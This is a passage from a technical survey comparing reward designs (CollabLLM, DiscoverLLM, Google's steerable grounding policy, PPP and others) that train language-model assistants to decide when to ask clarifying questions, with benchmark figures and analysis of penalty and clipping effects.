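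Real users spent less time with CollabLLM. In a study, 201 crowd workers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight exchanges. Those with CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model, which had no instruction to ask questions, and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. Users of the prompted model therefore took about 6% longer than users of the untrained model. Wu and colleagues blame the prompted model's frequent unnecessary questions, and one participant complained of hearing the same ones "over and over". A CollabLLM user also reported having to repeat information. Because everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, much of the time saved probably came from quicker exchanges rather than fewer ones.

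Later tests by another group were less favourable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, rebuilt the document task with 50 articles and eight-turn conversations. CollabLLM scored 0.214 on a character-level version of BLEU, below the untrained model's 0.239, and their interactivity scores were almost equal, at 48 and 46. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions mixed with clear ones, CollabLLM had an F1 score of 0.197, above the untrained model's 0.174. CollabLLM's benefit seems to carry over to other tests better for ambiguous questions than for documents.

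### No sweep of the charge per token

Wu and colleagues varied the number of simulated turns from one to three and compared the full reward with rewards for the immediate reply, but they did not sweep λ. More simulated turns generally produced better documents and shorter conversations, and they chose two as a compromise between these gains and the computation required. The two values of λ were used on different tasks, so comparing them does not show the effect of the token charge. Two of the rewards for the immediate reply had no token charge, but they also lacked the simulated turns and the interactivity score. No run removed only the token charge, so it is unknown how much of the time saving it produced.

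The example in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running CollabLLM in an open-source training library, sets the penalty for mathematics at 0.0001 per token, a fifth of the value in the original experiments. The penalty for a 60-token exchange is then 0.006 instead of 0.03. Shirley Wu, the lead researcher on CollabLLM, helped write the guide. It tells users to adjust the weights to their task but gives no results for different settings.

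*CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) comes closest to testing the strength of the token penalty, in scientific conversations. It trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version of the CollabLLM reward that subtracted 0.0005 per token, then retrained it with a penalty of 0.0004, a higher weight on accuracy and a lower one on interactivity. On GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average answer grew from 479 to 1,295 tokens and accuracy fell from 30.0% to 22.7%. Answer length therefore changed greatly after a fairly small shift in the weights, but the token penalty was only one of the three weights that changed.

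Gaddipati and colleagues also removed the token penalty and a small formatting bonus from their own reward, which has additional terms for scientific quality. Answers on GPQA-D grew from 611 to 1,966 tokens, and accuracy dropped from 31.7% to 23.1%. But the success rate rose from 36.9% to 48.3% on MINT, a test in which the model solves problems over several turns with tools and feedback.

In a third variation, CollabLLM multiplied every weight by 0.7 and found little change, which it took as a sign of robustness. The training data consist of pairs in which the higher-scoring conversation counts as better, and multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every pair in the same order. The variation therefore doesn't test the strength of the token penalty relative to the other terms. None of these experiments measured how often the model asked questions.

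### DiscoverLLM: charging only for long replies

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for users who don't yet know what they want. Asking such a user "What kind of tone do you want?" achieves little, while showing two contrasting drafts may help. Their simulated user has a tree of preferences, from broad ones such as "includes an animal" to specific ones such as "includes a tabby cat", and becomes aware of a preference when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that fits. Each reply earns

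R = newly discovered preferences − min(0.001 × tokens above the threshold, 1)

The penalty starts above 250 tokens in preference training and above 500 in GRPO. A 60-token question gets no penalty under either threshold. With the lower one, a 600-token draft gets a penalty of 0.35, and the penalty reaches its maximum at 1,250 tokens. It is calculated separately for each reply and ignores the user's text, so a model can ask ten short questions over ten turns without any penalty.

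Kim and colleagues used preference training on Qwen3-8B to produce one model with this reward and another without the length penalty. The model trained without the penalty had a higher discovery score (the share of preferences revealed), at 48.7 compared with 46.6. Its conversations were 2.2% longer, averaging 2,882 tokens compared with 2,820. They conclude that the penalty controls verbosity while the discovery term drives performance.

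The test can't show much about the penalty, because both models learned from the same conversations. At each turn, the full reward had determined which of two replies continued the dialogue. Removing the penalty changed only which reply counted as better at a given turn, not the conversation leading up to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The formula also limits the test, because a discovered preference is worth 1 and the penalty can't exceed 1. Length can therefore decide which reply ranks higher only when both uncover the same number of preferences. Training may explain little of even the small effect on length. The untrained model used 3,452 tokens without special instructions and 2,831 with a prompt about helping users discover their preferences, almost the same as the model trained with the penalty. Removing the penalty also couldn't show what happens when short questions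 are penalized less, because short replies were already exempt.

### Charging for turns as well as tokens

A token charge counts the user's reading and typing but not the interruption, which even a short question causes. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, therefore combine a charge on turns with charges on the user's and the assistant's text:

effort = 0.5 × turns ÷ N + 0.1 × min(1, user tokens ÷ Bᵤ) + 0.4 × min(1, assistant tokens ÷ Bₐ)

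R = task score − 0.01 × effort

N, the maximum number of turns, is 4 for mathematics and 6 for coding and writing. Bᵤ is 332 tokens for mathematics and 2,000 for coding and writing, and Bₐ is 1,024 for mathematics, 600 for coding and 900 for writing.

The penalty for one more turn is 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.00125 in mathematics and 0.00083 in coding and writing. Including the text of a 40-token question and a 20-token reply, the total is about 0.0015 in mathematics, 0.0011 in coding and 0.0010 in writing. A question in mathematics is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 0.15 percentage points. The penalty for the longest possible conversation is only 0.01.

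The next table compares that short question with a 500-token draft that gets a 20-token reply, assuming that neither reaches a ceiling.

| Reward | Short question | Long draft |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, code and mathematics | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| CollabLLM, documents | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| DiscoverLLM, 250-token threshold | 0 | 0.25 |
| Collaborative Theory of Mind, coding | 0.0011 | 0.0042 |

CollabLLM's penalty for the draft is almost nine times its penalty for the question, and under the mixed penalty the ratio is nearly four. A penalty based only on turns would be the same for both, so short questions would lose the advantage they have under a token penalty.

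The mixed penalty is much smaller for a token the user types than for one the user reads (about a thirteenth as large in coding and about a ninth in writing), although typing is usually more work.

Zeng and colleagues' model, built on Qwen3-8B, chooses at each turn whether to ask, draft or submit. Before it shows a draft, it predicts how the user would respond and revises the draft if it expects a complaint, up to three times. The user never sees the discarded versions, and they don't count towards the effort cost. Zeng and colleagues trained the model with the effort weight at 0.01 and again with the weight at zero:

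| Measure | Effort weight | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score (0–100) | 0.01 | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| | 0 | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |
| Assistant turns | 0.01 | 1.78 | 3.57 | 4.89 |
| | 0 | 1.71 | 3.98 | 6.00 |
| Assistant tokens | 0.01 | 541 | 460 | 960 |
| | 0 | 871 | 527 | 1,396 |

Without the length penalty, scores were slightly higher and conversations were longer, with every writing conversation reaching the six-turn limit. The differences in score are uncertain, since each coding score has a standard error of about three points. The penalty's effect on length is surprisingly large, given that the penalty can never exceed 0.01. GRPO probably explains part of this effect, because it divides by the spread of rewards, which magnifies small differences in the penalty between attempts with similar task scores.

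The effect was less consistent in a second pair of models, which had not been trained to predict the user's replies. The length penalty cut the assistant's text from 581 to 290 tokens in mathematics, but the text grew slightly in coding and writing. Zeng and colleagues tested only weights of 0.01 and zero, and all their users were simulated.

The trained model almost stopped asking questions on two of the three tasks. Questions made up 0% of its decisions in mathematics, 2.9% in coding and 32.7% in writing. The charge for length can't be the reason in mathematics, because a model trained on the task score alone didn't ask there either. Zeng and colleagues note that the mathematics problems are fully stated. The user also reacts to wrong answers, and the conversation ends only when a correct one appears or the turns run out, so a wrong guess does little harm beyond using up a turn.

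In coding, the model trained on the task score alone asked questions in 27.0% of its decisions. The model also trained with an effort penalty and to predict the user asked them in 2.9%. Either addition, or both, could explain the drop.

A final experiment encouraged the model to ask more questions by rewarding it for varying its choice between asking, drafting and submitting. The share of questions rose by 22 percentage points in mathematics, 18 in coding and 13 in writing, while task scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively. The bonus rewarded variety whether or not a question was useful, so the result is evidence against indiscriminate asking but doesn't show whether a smaller penalty on conversation length would have produced better questions.

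## Google's steerable policy: one model trained on many prices

Berant and colleagues at Google put the penalty for asking a question in the prompt and train one model to change its behaviour when the numbers in the prompt change, so a less patient user does not need a separate model. The same model can serve a driver using a voice assistant, who may prefer a short question to a long list of possible answers, and someone at a desk, who may prefer the list. The researchers call it a steerable grounding policy (SGP), where "grounding" means making sure that the user and the assistant have the same request in mind.

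### The reward and the three choices

Each conversation earns

R = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The penalty per question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, which would be 0, 0.02 or 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The penalty per word of an answer, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5, so a ten-word answer subtracts 1, 7 or 50 points.

The accuracy measure is F1, the word overlap between the user's final answer and the correct one, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit. In one of Berant and colleagues' examples, the model gives "April 1, 2017" as the date of a takeover that happened on April 1, 2016. Two of the three words match, so the answer scores about 67 out of 100.

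The assistant can answer, ask a question, or list an answer for each meaning it considers likely. The simulated user knows the intended meaning and picks the relevant part of a list. The prompt includes the formula, the two prices and worked examples. One example is about the year "the first Harry Potter" came out, which could mean the book or the film. It assumes that a guess is right half the time and takes one word, while a list takes 15. The table shows the best choice and its expected reward under those assumptions for each of the nine pairs of prices used in training.

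| Charge per word (β) | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ask, 99.9 | List, 98.5 | List, 98.5 |
| 0.7 | Ask, 99.3 | Ask, 97.3 | List, 89.5 |
| 5 | Ask, 95 | Ask, 93 | Ask, 75 |

Asking is the better choice here because it adds 50 points of accuracy, while guessing never scores more than 49.9. Guessing becomes the best choice when one meaning is much more likely than the other. If 90% of users mean the book, a guess scores 85 at the highest prices and a question scores 75.

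Berant and colleagues trained and tested on two sets of questions. AmbigQA contains factual questions that the model must answer from memory. One asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. PACIFIC contains questions about financial tables that only the assistant sees. Ambiguous questions outnumber clear ones two to one in their version of AmbigQA and make up half of their version of PACIFIC. The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, as both assistant and user.

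### Choosing which conversations to imitate

The training method is reinforced self-training (ReST), in which a model learns to imitate its own best conversations. One round works as follows:

1. The current model holds 192 conversations per query with the simulated user, each at a randomly chosen pair of prices.
2. A program discards conversations with very low accuracy and those in which the simulated user ignored the assistant's answer.
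3. For each query and pair of prices, the program groups the remaining conversations by what the assistant did. With at most one question allowed, there are four possibilities: a single answer or a list, with or without a question first.
4. It averages the rewards for each of the four, first within each meaning of the query and then across meanings, and selects the one with the highest average.
5. For each meaning, it keeps the highest-scoring conversation of the selected type, and the model trains on its own turns in those conversations.

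Berant and colleagues run three rounds, each starting from the latest model. The simulated user stays the same throughout.

The simpler method of keeping only the single best conversation would reward lucky guesses. Suppose the model always gives the men's total for Louisville, and ignore the penalty for words. At α = 2, asking first scores 98 whichever team the user means, while guessing scores 100 if the user means the men's team and 0 if the user means the women's. The best single conversation is therefore a guess, even though guessing averages only 50. The average has to cover all the meanings, because if the conversation were repeated only with a user who means the men's team, the guess would be right every time. Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t lie to your friends*, had used a similar training loop to teach models when to rely on their own knowledge and when to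 use tools or hedge.

To test the grouping step, Berant and colleagues ran one round without it. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the reward was −11.5, compared with 2.0 for one round with grouping. On PACIFIC, grouping added only one to two and a half points. Accuracy on the AmbigQA questions was slightly higher without grouping, at 18.4 compared with 17.3, so the whole loss came from charges, which averaged 30 points per conversation instead of 15. Lucky guesses do not explain this well, because guesses are short and carry no question charge, so a model that had learned to guess too often should have incurred lower charges.

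The second step may also weaken the protection against lucky guesses. It removed 66% of AmbigQA conversations for low accuracy in the first round and 52% in the third. Many of these were presumably wrong guesses, and the program removes them before it calculates the averages. Guessing will therefore look better than it is unless a meaning with no surviving guesses counts as zero.

The method does not divide rewards by their spread, so it avoids the cancellation that affects GRPO. Prices matter only when they change which type of conversation has the highest average reward. If asking raises accuracy on a query by 10 points, prices of 12 and 20 points produce the same training examples.

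### Testing the break-even rule

Berant and colleagues also forced the untrained model either to answer every query immediately or to ask a question every time. The difference in accuracy between the two gives the average break-even charge.

| Items | Answers at once (F1) | Always asks (F1) | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, ambiguous | 52.25 | 62.70 | 10.45 |
| PACIFIC, clear | 71.52 | 68.85 | −2.67 |
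| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 14.33 | 16.30 | 1.97 |
| AmbigQA, clear | 35.58 | 31.86 | −3.72 |

On ambiguous PACIFIC items, asking a question gains 10.45 points before the charge, so it is worth asking at a charge of 2 but not at 20. The three charges average 7.33, so asking should raise the average reward by 10.45 − 7.33 = 3.12 points. The actual rise was 3.04.

On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the average gain from asking is slightly smaller than a question penalty of 2. Based on the accuracy figures, asking should have lowered the average reward by 5.4 points, but the reward fell by 10.9. The other 5.5 points must come from the word penalty, and they correspond to final answers about three words longer. At 0.7 per word, the penalty for three more words roughly cancels the gain from asking, so asking would barely break even without a question penalty.

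Asking lowers accuracy on clear items, whereas the simple break-even rule assumes it has no effect. A needless question may distract the model, and when the simulated user's version of the query doesn't contain the answer, the user has to say it doesn't know. A model that cannot tell ambiguous items from clear ones therefore benefits from always asking only if enough items are ambiguous. With equal numbers of each, as in this version of PACIFIC, always asking gains 3.9 points on average, which exceeds a penalty of 2. In the full set, where Li and colleagues count 16% of the items as ambiguous, the same accuracy changes on ambiguous and clear items give an average loss of 0.6 points, even with no penalty for asking.

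A model can also raise the break-even charge by asking better questions. In one PACIFIC example, a table lists "transition costs and project assets" under two categories, and the user asks in which year the amount was below 100 million. The trained model asks which category the user means and gives the right year, 2020. The untrained model asks what "less than 100 million" means, gets the reply "Under 100 million", and wrongly answers 2018.

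### What the trained model did

The next table gives averages over all nine pairs of prices. "Prompted with reasoning" is the untrained model with instructions to estimate the reward of each option in writing before choosing. "Fine-tuned to answer" is the model trained only on the best direct answers. The oracle uses SGP's own conversations but picks the course of action that turned out best on average for each query and pair of prices.

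| Data | Policy | Reward, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Prompted | −34.5 | −15.0 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| | Prompted with reasoning | −20.1 | −5.0 | 53.9% | 48.3% |
| | Answers at once | 1.3 | 26.7 | 0% | 0% |
| | Always asks | −9.6 | 8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned to answer | 3.6 | 31.0 | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| | SGP | 6.6 | 31.4 | 40.2% | 26.5% |
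| | Oracle | 15.8 | 42.1 | 35.8% | 20.0% |
| PACIFIC | Prompted | 11.5 | 42.4 | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| | Prompted with reasoning | 33.0 | 52.1 | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| | Answers at once | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0% | 0% |
| | Always asks | 45.5 | 46.9 | 100% | 100% |
| | Fine-tuned to answer | 13.6 | 41.8 | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| | SGP | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| | Oracle | 65.2 | 71.0 | 43.5% | 15.6% |

SGP had the highest reward of any real policy on both kinds of item in both datasets, but its large lead over the prompted model came mostly from shorter answers. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, its reward was 41 points higher than the prompted model's. Accuracy contributed less than 4 of those points, and lower penalties for asking questions can account for at most 7, which leaves at least 30 from shorter answers.

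The policy that always answers at once is a better comparison, because its answers are already short. SGP beat it by about 5 points on AmbigQA, and on PACIFIC by about 12 points on ambiguous items and 9 on clear ones. On clear AmbigQA questions, SGP led the model fine-tuned to answer by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, so learning when to ask added nothing measurable. The gains on PACIFIC are more convincing. SGP asked on fewer than half of the ambiguous items but had an F1 of 65.7 on them, compared with 62.7 for the untrained model that always asks.

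SGP asked about as often as the oracle on ambiguous PACIFIC items, and 5 to 6 points more often on clear items in both sets. It still scored 5 to 11 points lower than the oracle, so it must have asked some of its questions on the wrong queries. The oracle's score may overstate what is achievable, because the oracle chooses in hindsight among averages that are partly due to luck.

An ask rate of 20.6% on clear items matters more when most requests are clear. If SGP's rates carried over to the full PACIFIC set, with 16% of items ambiguous, about 72% of its questions would be needless.

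### Raising the price

The next table shows how often each model asked a question at each of the three charges. The results for the smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, come from additional experiments. The two Gemini Flash models date from 2025.

| Model | Data | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP, Gemma 2 9B | AmbigQA | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| SGP, Gemma 2 2B | PACIFIC | 35.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% |
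| SGP, Qwen 3 4B | PACIFIC | 6.3% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | PACIFIC | 19.8% | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B, prompted | PACIFIC | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | AmbigQA | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

All three trained models asked less as the penalty per question rose, with 2.5 to 3 times less asking at the highest penalty than at the lowest. The main model also gave lists less often as the penalty per word rose, from 28.9% of AmbigQA conversations at 0.1 per word to 9.5% at 5.

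Qwen's low rates show how much the method depends on the starting model, which can imitate only what it has already tried. Before training, Qwen asked a question in 3.4% of conversations, or about seven out of 192, which is fewer than one for each pair of prices. Most of its improvement came from shorter answers. On ambiguous items its reward rose from −265.9 to 3.8, and only about 10 of those 270 points came from accuracy.

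Because the ask rate can fall without the model dropping the right questions, Berant and colleagues checked individual queries. They compared what SGP did at α = 0 and α = 20 with the best action at each penalty. On PACIFIC, SGP made the correct change on 62% of the queries that called for one, and 58% of the changes it made were correct. On AmbigQA the figures were 45% and 49%. The prompted models did worse on both datasets. When the penalty on words changed instead, SGP made only 9% of the necessary changes on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC. Berant and colleagues suggest this is because the original model produced better examples of questions than of lists.

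They also tested values of α that never appeared in training. SGP's ask rate fell steadily as α rose, and the new values produced rates between those of the neighbouring training values. This is useful because the interesting values of α lie between the ones used in training. For example, the average gain on ambiguous PACIFIC items is 10.45, which falls between the training values 2 and 20.

But the training examples cannot show at what charge in that range asking stops being worthwhile for a particular query. Suppose asking gains 4 points on one query and 18 on another. For both, the model should ask at a charge of 2 and not at 20. At a charge of 10, it should ask only about the second. The test shows that the model asks about some intermediate number of queries, but not whether it picks the right ones. Berant and colleagues also kept the word charge at 5 while varying α, which penalises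 lists so heavily that the choice is mostly between asking and guessing.

### Stating a price without training

The prompted Gemma 2 9B asked more often on AmbigQA as the stated price of a question rose. When it reasoned in writing first, its ask rate neither rose nor fell with the price. Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled its ask rate between the lowest price and the highest. A developer who wrote a high price into the prompt to reduce questions would have got more of them. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less as the price rose, but it gave lists in 58% to 67% of conversations. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions was 30.6, above SGP's 19.9, and its reward was −19.9.

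Other experiments suggest that merely mentioning a cost can make a model choose the costly option more often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) let seven open models answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert at a stated cost. Introducing a cost of 0.1 points, where a correct answer earned 1, made four of the models consult the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often. Five of the seven also consulted the expert more often when the prompt said that the expert would reply after 0 seconds and no points were at stake.

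At the highest penalty for consulting the expert, 1.5 points, a correct expert answer scored lower than the model's own wrong answer. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. They could read the numbers and tell which of two was larger, but when they had to combine accuracy and the penalty, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. Asking a user what a request means is a different task, but it also requires weighing a stated penalty against an uncertain gain.

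*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* shows how large the loss from the mistake can be in simulated robots. For the two models studied most closely, asking was worthwhile only when a question cost less than about 5.3 retries. Qwen asked in every episode whatever the cost, and when a question cost 10 retries, it wasted the equivalent of 4.6 to 6.3 retries per episode.

You and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have affected their results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked models whether to act on a prediction or pass the decision to a person, with the penalty for an error set at four times the penalty for passing it on. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without the penalties in the prompt, 63.9% with them, and 78.8% with both the penalties and extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both. Stating the penalties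 can therefore work for some reasoning models. This task was easier in one respect, though, because the prompt gave the accuracy of the prediction, whereas a model deciding whether to ask a clarifying question has to estimate its own chance of being right.

Training produced larger improvements in both studies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations, after which it chose correctly in almost every case, including on decisions it had never seen. Without the stated accuracy, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. In the study by You and colleagues, fine-tuning cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. However, the trained models were less consistent when the expert's accuracy and cost changed together in a way that left the expected score the same. Berant and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on SGP.

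A developer can also calculate separately from the model's answer whether a question is worth asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant estimates how likely each possible intent is and how much each candidate question would improve its decision. It asks the best question if the estimated improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question, and otherwise acts. Changing the penalty requires no training, but the assistant needs good estimates of the user's likely intents, and its questions have to be multiple-choice or yes-no.

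### One question, a simulated user and assumed prices

Berant and colleagues allow at most one question per conversation because a query in their data typically has only one ambiguous aspect. Their experiments therefore cannot show how α would affect whether SGP asks a second or later question. The largest model they trained has nine billion parameters, so the results also do not show how much training a stronger model would need.

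Replacing the simulated user with another small model, Gemma 3 4B, gave similar results, but the researchers did not test SGP with people. They also treated every meaning of a query as equally likely. If most people who ask about Louisville mean the men's team, a guess will be right more often than it was in training, and SGP will ask at some prices where guessing is better.

The penalty values are also assumptions. Berant and colleagues chose three values for each penalty and did not measure whether a real user would give up closer to 2 points of accuracy or 20 to avoid a question. They suggest inferring the values from users' preferences or feedback, but leave that to future work.

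## PPP: charging by how much effort a question costs the user

A fixed penalty such as Google's α is the same whether the user can answer from memory or has to search through documentation. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases the penalty on how much work the answer takes. Its method, PPP, is named after three goals: productivity (completing the task), proactivity (asking useful questions without annoying the user) and personalization (following the user's preferences). PPP trains agents in UserVille, an environment of simulated users.

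### Vague requests and users with preferences

Most tests for AI agents come with precise instructions, so an agent has no reason to ask anything. Sun and colleagues made the instructions in two such tests vague. The first, SWE-Bench, consists of bug reports from software projects. For training they used a simpler version, function localisation, in which the agent only has to find the functions that need changing. It is scored by F1, which falls when the agent misses a function or names a wrong one. The second, BrowseComp-Plus, contains research questions that require many searches.

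A language model rewrote each prompt to be vague, keeping at most one key detail. The average SWE-Bench prompt shrank from 194 words to 11, and the average research question from 97 to 18. In one research question, the user asks which company in Nepal employed a biotechnologist, identified through a 2021 article, its number of co-authors and its source of funding. In the vague version, the user asks only which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal. The simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano in training, has the precise version and can answer questions from it.

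In function localisation, the agent scored 64.50 on precise prompts but 44.11 on vague ones when it could not ask for the missing details. Allowing questions did not help the untrained models, because they asked poor ones.

Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about how the agent should ask. Sun and colleagues used 12 in training and kept eight for testing. Many concern style, such as very short questions, or questions in Italian only. Others limit how much the agent may ask, or when:

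| Preference | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|
| No questions | 1 if the agent asks anything |
| All questions in one turn | 1 if the agent asks in more than one turn |
| Questions only at the beginning | 1 if the agent asks later |
| At least three questions | 1 for each turn with a question below three |
| Multiple-choice questions only | 0.5 for each question of another kind |
| Agent should try first | 0.1 for each question without a real obstacle behind it |

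An agent that fully complies with the user's preference earns a bonus of 0.05.

### Three classes of effort

Each time the simulated user answers a question, it also classifies the effort involved. A question is low-effort if the precise prompt contains the answer, and medium-effort if the user cannot or will not answer. It is high-effort if the user answers with information from outside the precise prompt, which stands for extra work such as reading documentation or exploring the code. The reward is

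R = task reward + effort term + preference term

The effort term is +0.05 if all the agent's questions are low-effort, −0.1 for each medium-effort question and −0.5 for each high-effort one.

PPP's effort term therefore doesn't penalize low-effort questions. The agent receives the bonus once per conversation and keeps all of it even if it asks ten such questions, whereas CollabLLM's token penalty would grow with each one. Only the preferences penalize the interruption itself.

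The two penalties make sense as a measure of the user's work, since the benefit of a good answer appears in the task reward. A question incurs a penalty of 0.5 if the user has to dig out a missing error message, even if the agent then finds the bug, but only 0.1 if the user replies "I don't know". A question that is hard for the user to answer therefore has to be very useful to be worth asking.

The low-effort class is also broad. It includes questions about details the agent already has, because those details are in the precise prompt too. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) classifies questions about software bugs by nearly the same test, but puts such questions in a separate class, "redundant". PPP has no such class, so its effort term does not discourage over-asking when the prompt is precise.

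### The rule about silent wrong answers

For evaluation, Sun and colleagues classify a conversation by its most demanding question. They also count it as high-effort if the prompt was vague and the agent gave a wrong answer without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

Such a rule would penalize guessing if it were used in training, but it appears only in the description of the evaluation. The training reward subtracts 0.5 for each high-effort question, so it subtracts nothing when the agent asks no questions. Including the rule would have made little difference. A completely wrong answer has a task reward of 0, so the penalty would bring the total to −0.5, and the training method treats any total below 0 as 0. An agent that guesses wrongly during training therefore loses only the task reward and perhaps the small bonus.

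### What clipping the reward does

Sun and colleagues train with a version of GRPO and clip each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1. The next table shows the clipped reward, with the original total in brackets where clipping changes it. The table leaves out preferences and assumes that an agent must ask at least one question to earn the effort bonus, which fits the bonus's stated purpose of encouraging necessary questions. The middle column applies if the task reward gives partial credit, as F1 does.

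| Questions asked | Task failed | Half credit | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| One low-effort | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1 (1.05) |
| One medium-effort | 0 (−0.10) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One high-effort | 0 (−0.50) | 0 | 0.50 |

On a failed task the penalties vanish and the bonus remains. On a perfect one the bonus vanishes and the penalties remain.

Clipping changes how much a question must help to be worth asking. Suppose every result is either perfect or a failure, and the agent succeeds with probability p₀ if it guesses and p₁ if it asks. Guessing earns p₀ on average. Asking a medium-effort question earns 0.9 × p₁, because the penalty applies only after a success, so p₁ must be about 1.11 times p₀ to break even. A high-effort question earns 0.5 × p₁, so p₁ must be twice p₀. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time by guessing, a medium-effort question must raise its success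 rate to about 22%, and a high-effort question must raise it to 40%. Without clipping, those thresholds would be 30% and 70%. Clipping therefore penalizes bad questions least on the hardest tasks, where the agent would probably have failed without asking.

Group normalisation also distorts the effort term. If four attempts are all perfect except that one includes a bad question, that attempt gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.5. If all four attempts fail and one includes a low-effort question, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, however small the bonus. On tasks the agent can't yet solve, the effort term just trains it to ask easy questions.

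The published formula is also odd in that it clips each attempt's reward but takes the mean and the spread from the unclipped rewards. Suppose all four attempts in a group are perfect and two of them earn the bonus. The unclipped rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.025 and a spread of 0.025. After clipping, each attempt has a reward of 1, so all four get an advantage of −1 and training makes them less likely, even though they are perfect. This may be only a slip in the notation. If the program clips first and then calculates the mean, the four attempts tie and the group has no effect on training.

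### When the preference sets the price

For some users, the preference matters far more than the effort class. With a user who wants no questions, an agent that asks nothing earns at least 0.05 for complying, even if it fails the task. An agent that asks one low-effort question and produces a perfect result earns 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. Asking can therefore never earn more than staying silent, however much the answer would help, so the preference works as a question cap of zero.

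For a user who wants at least three questions, by contrast, a perfect result without any questions totals 1 − 3 = −2, which clipping raises to 0. The agent can earn a substantial reward only by asking in three separate turns, even if it doesn't need the answers.

A single question can also incur more than one penalty. A user who accepts only multiple-choice questions answers any other kind with "I don't know", which makes the question medium-effort. By the stated rules, the agent then loses 0.5 for breaking the preference and another 0.1 for effort.

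Preferences thus provide a training signal about when and how to ask, much as the numerical penalties did in Google's experiments. Training also raised the model's average score on the eight preferences it had not seen. In a version trained without the preference term, that score rose at first, then declined after about 100 training steps. Compliance with one of the eight, which required questions in JSON format, fell from nearly 1.00 to about 0.30.

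### With and without the effort term

The trained model started from Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model with 36 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues tested it on vague prompts and averaged the results over all 20 preferences. The proactivity score appears to be the percentage of conversations that count as low-effort.

In function localisation, training with the full reward raised proactivity from 43.70 to 75.55. Training on the task and preferences alone, without the effort term, lowered it to 37.75, so the agent became slightly more of a burden on the user than before. The task score was 56.26 with the effort term and 53.35 without it. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent with no incentive to ask good questions asks many poor ones and neglects the real obstacles. The effort term made a smaller difference on BrowseComp-Plus.

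The proactivity score partly measures how often the agent guesses wrongly, because a wrong answer given without asking a question counts as high-effort. The untrained model asked questions on only half of the vague prompts, so wrong guesses probably explain much of its low score. The model trained without the effort term seems instead to have scored badly because its questions were poor.

The next table gives direct counts of the questions in a smaller experiment. "Good" presumably means low-effort, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

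| Effort term in training | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalties eliminated 96% of the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones, which carried no penalty. One would expect this if the agent cannot tell in advance how the user will classify a question, because it would then face the average penalty every time it asks. Without the effort term, 49% of its questions were bad, so the average penalty per question would be about 0.05 if all of those were medium-effort and about 0.24 if all were high-effort.

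The bonus brought back some of the good questions, raising their number from 0.72 to 1.02, without adding bad ones. Some of those still missing may have been unnecessary, since an agent that asks almost five questions probably doesn't need them all. Without task scores, we can't tell whether the agent lost anything useful.

Sun and colleagues say they chose the penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 empirically, to balance the amount of questioning and prevent the agent from exploiting the reward. But this experiment only switched the penalties and the bonus on or off, so it doesn't show whether a penalty of 0.2 for high-effort questions would have kept more of the good questions, or whether the two classes need different penalties.

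### How asking changed during training

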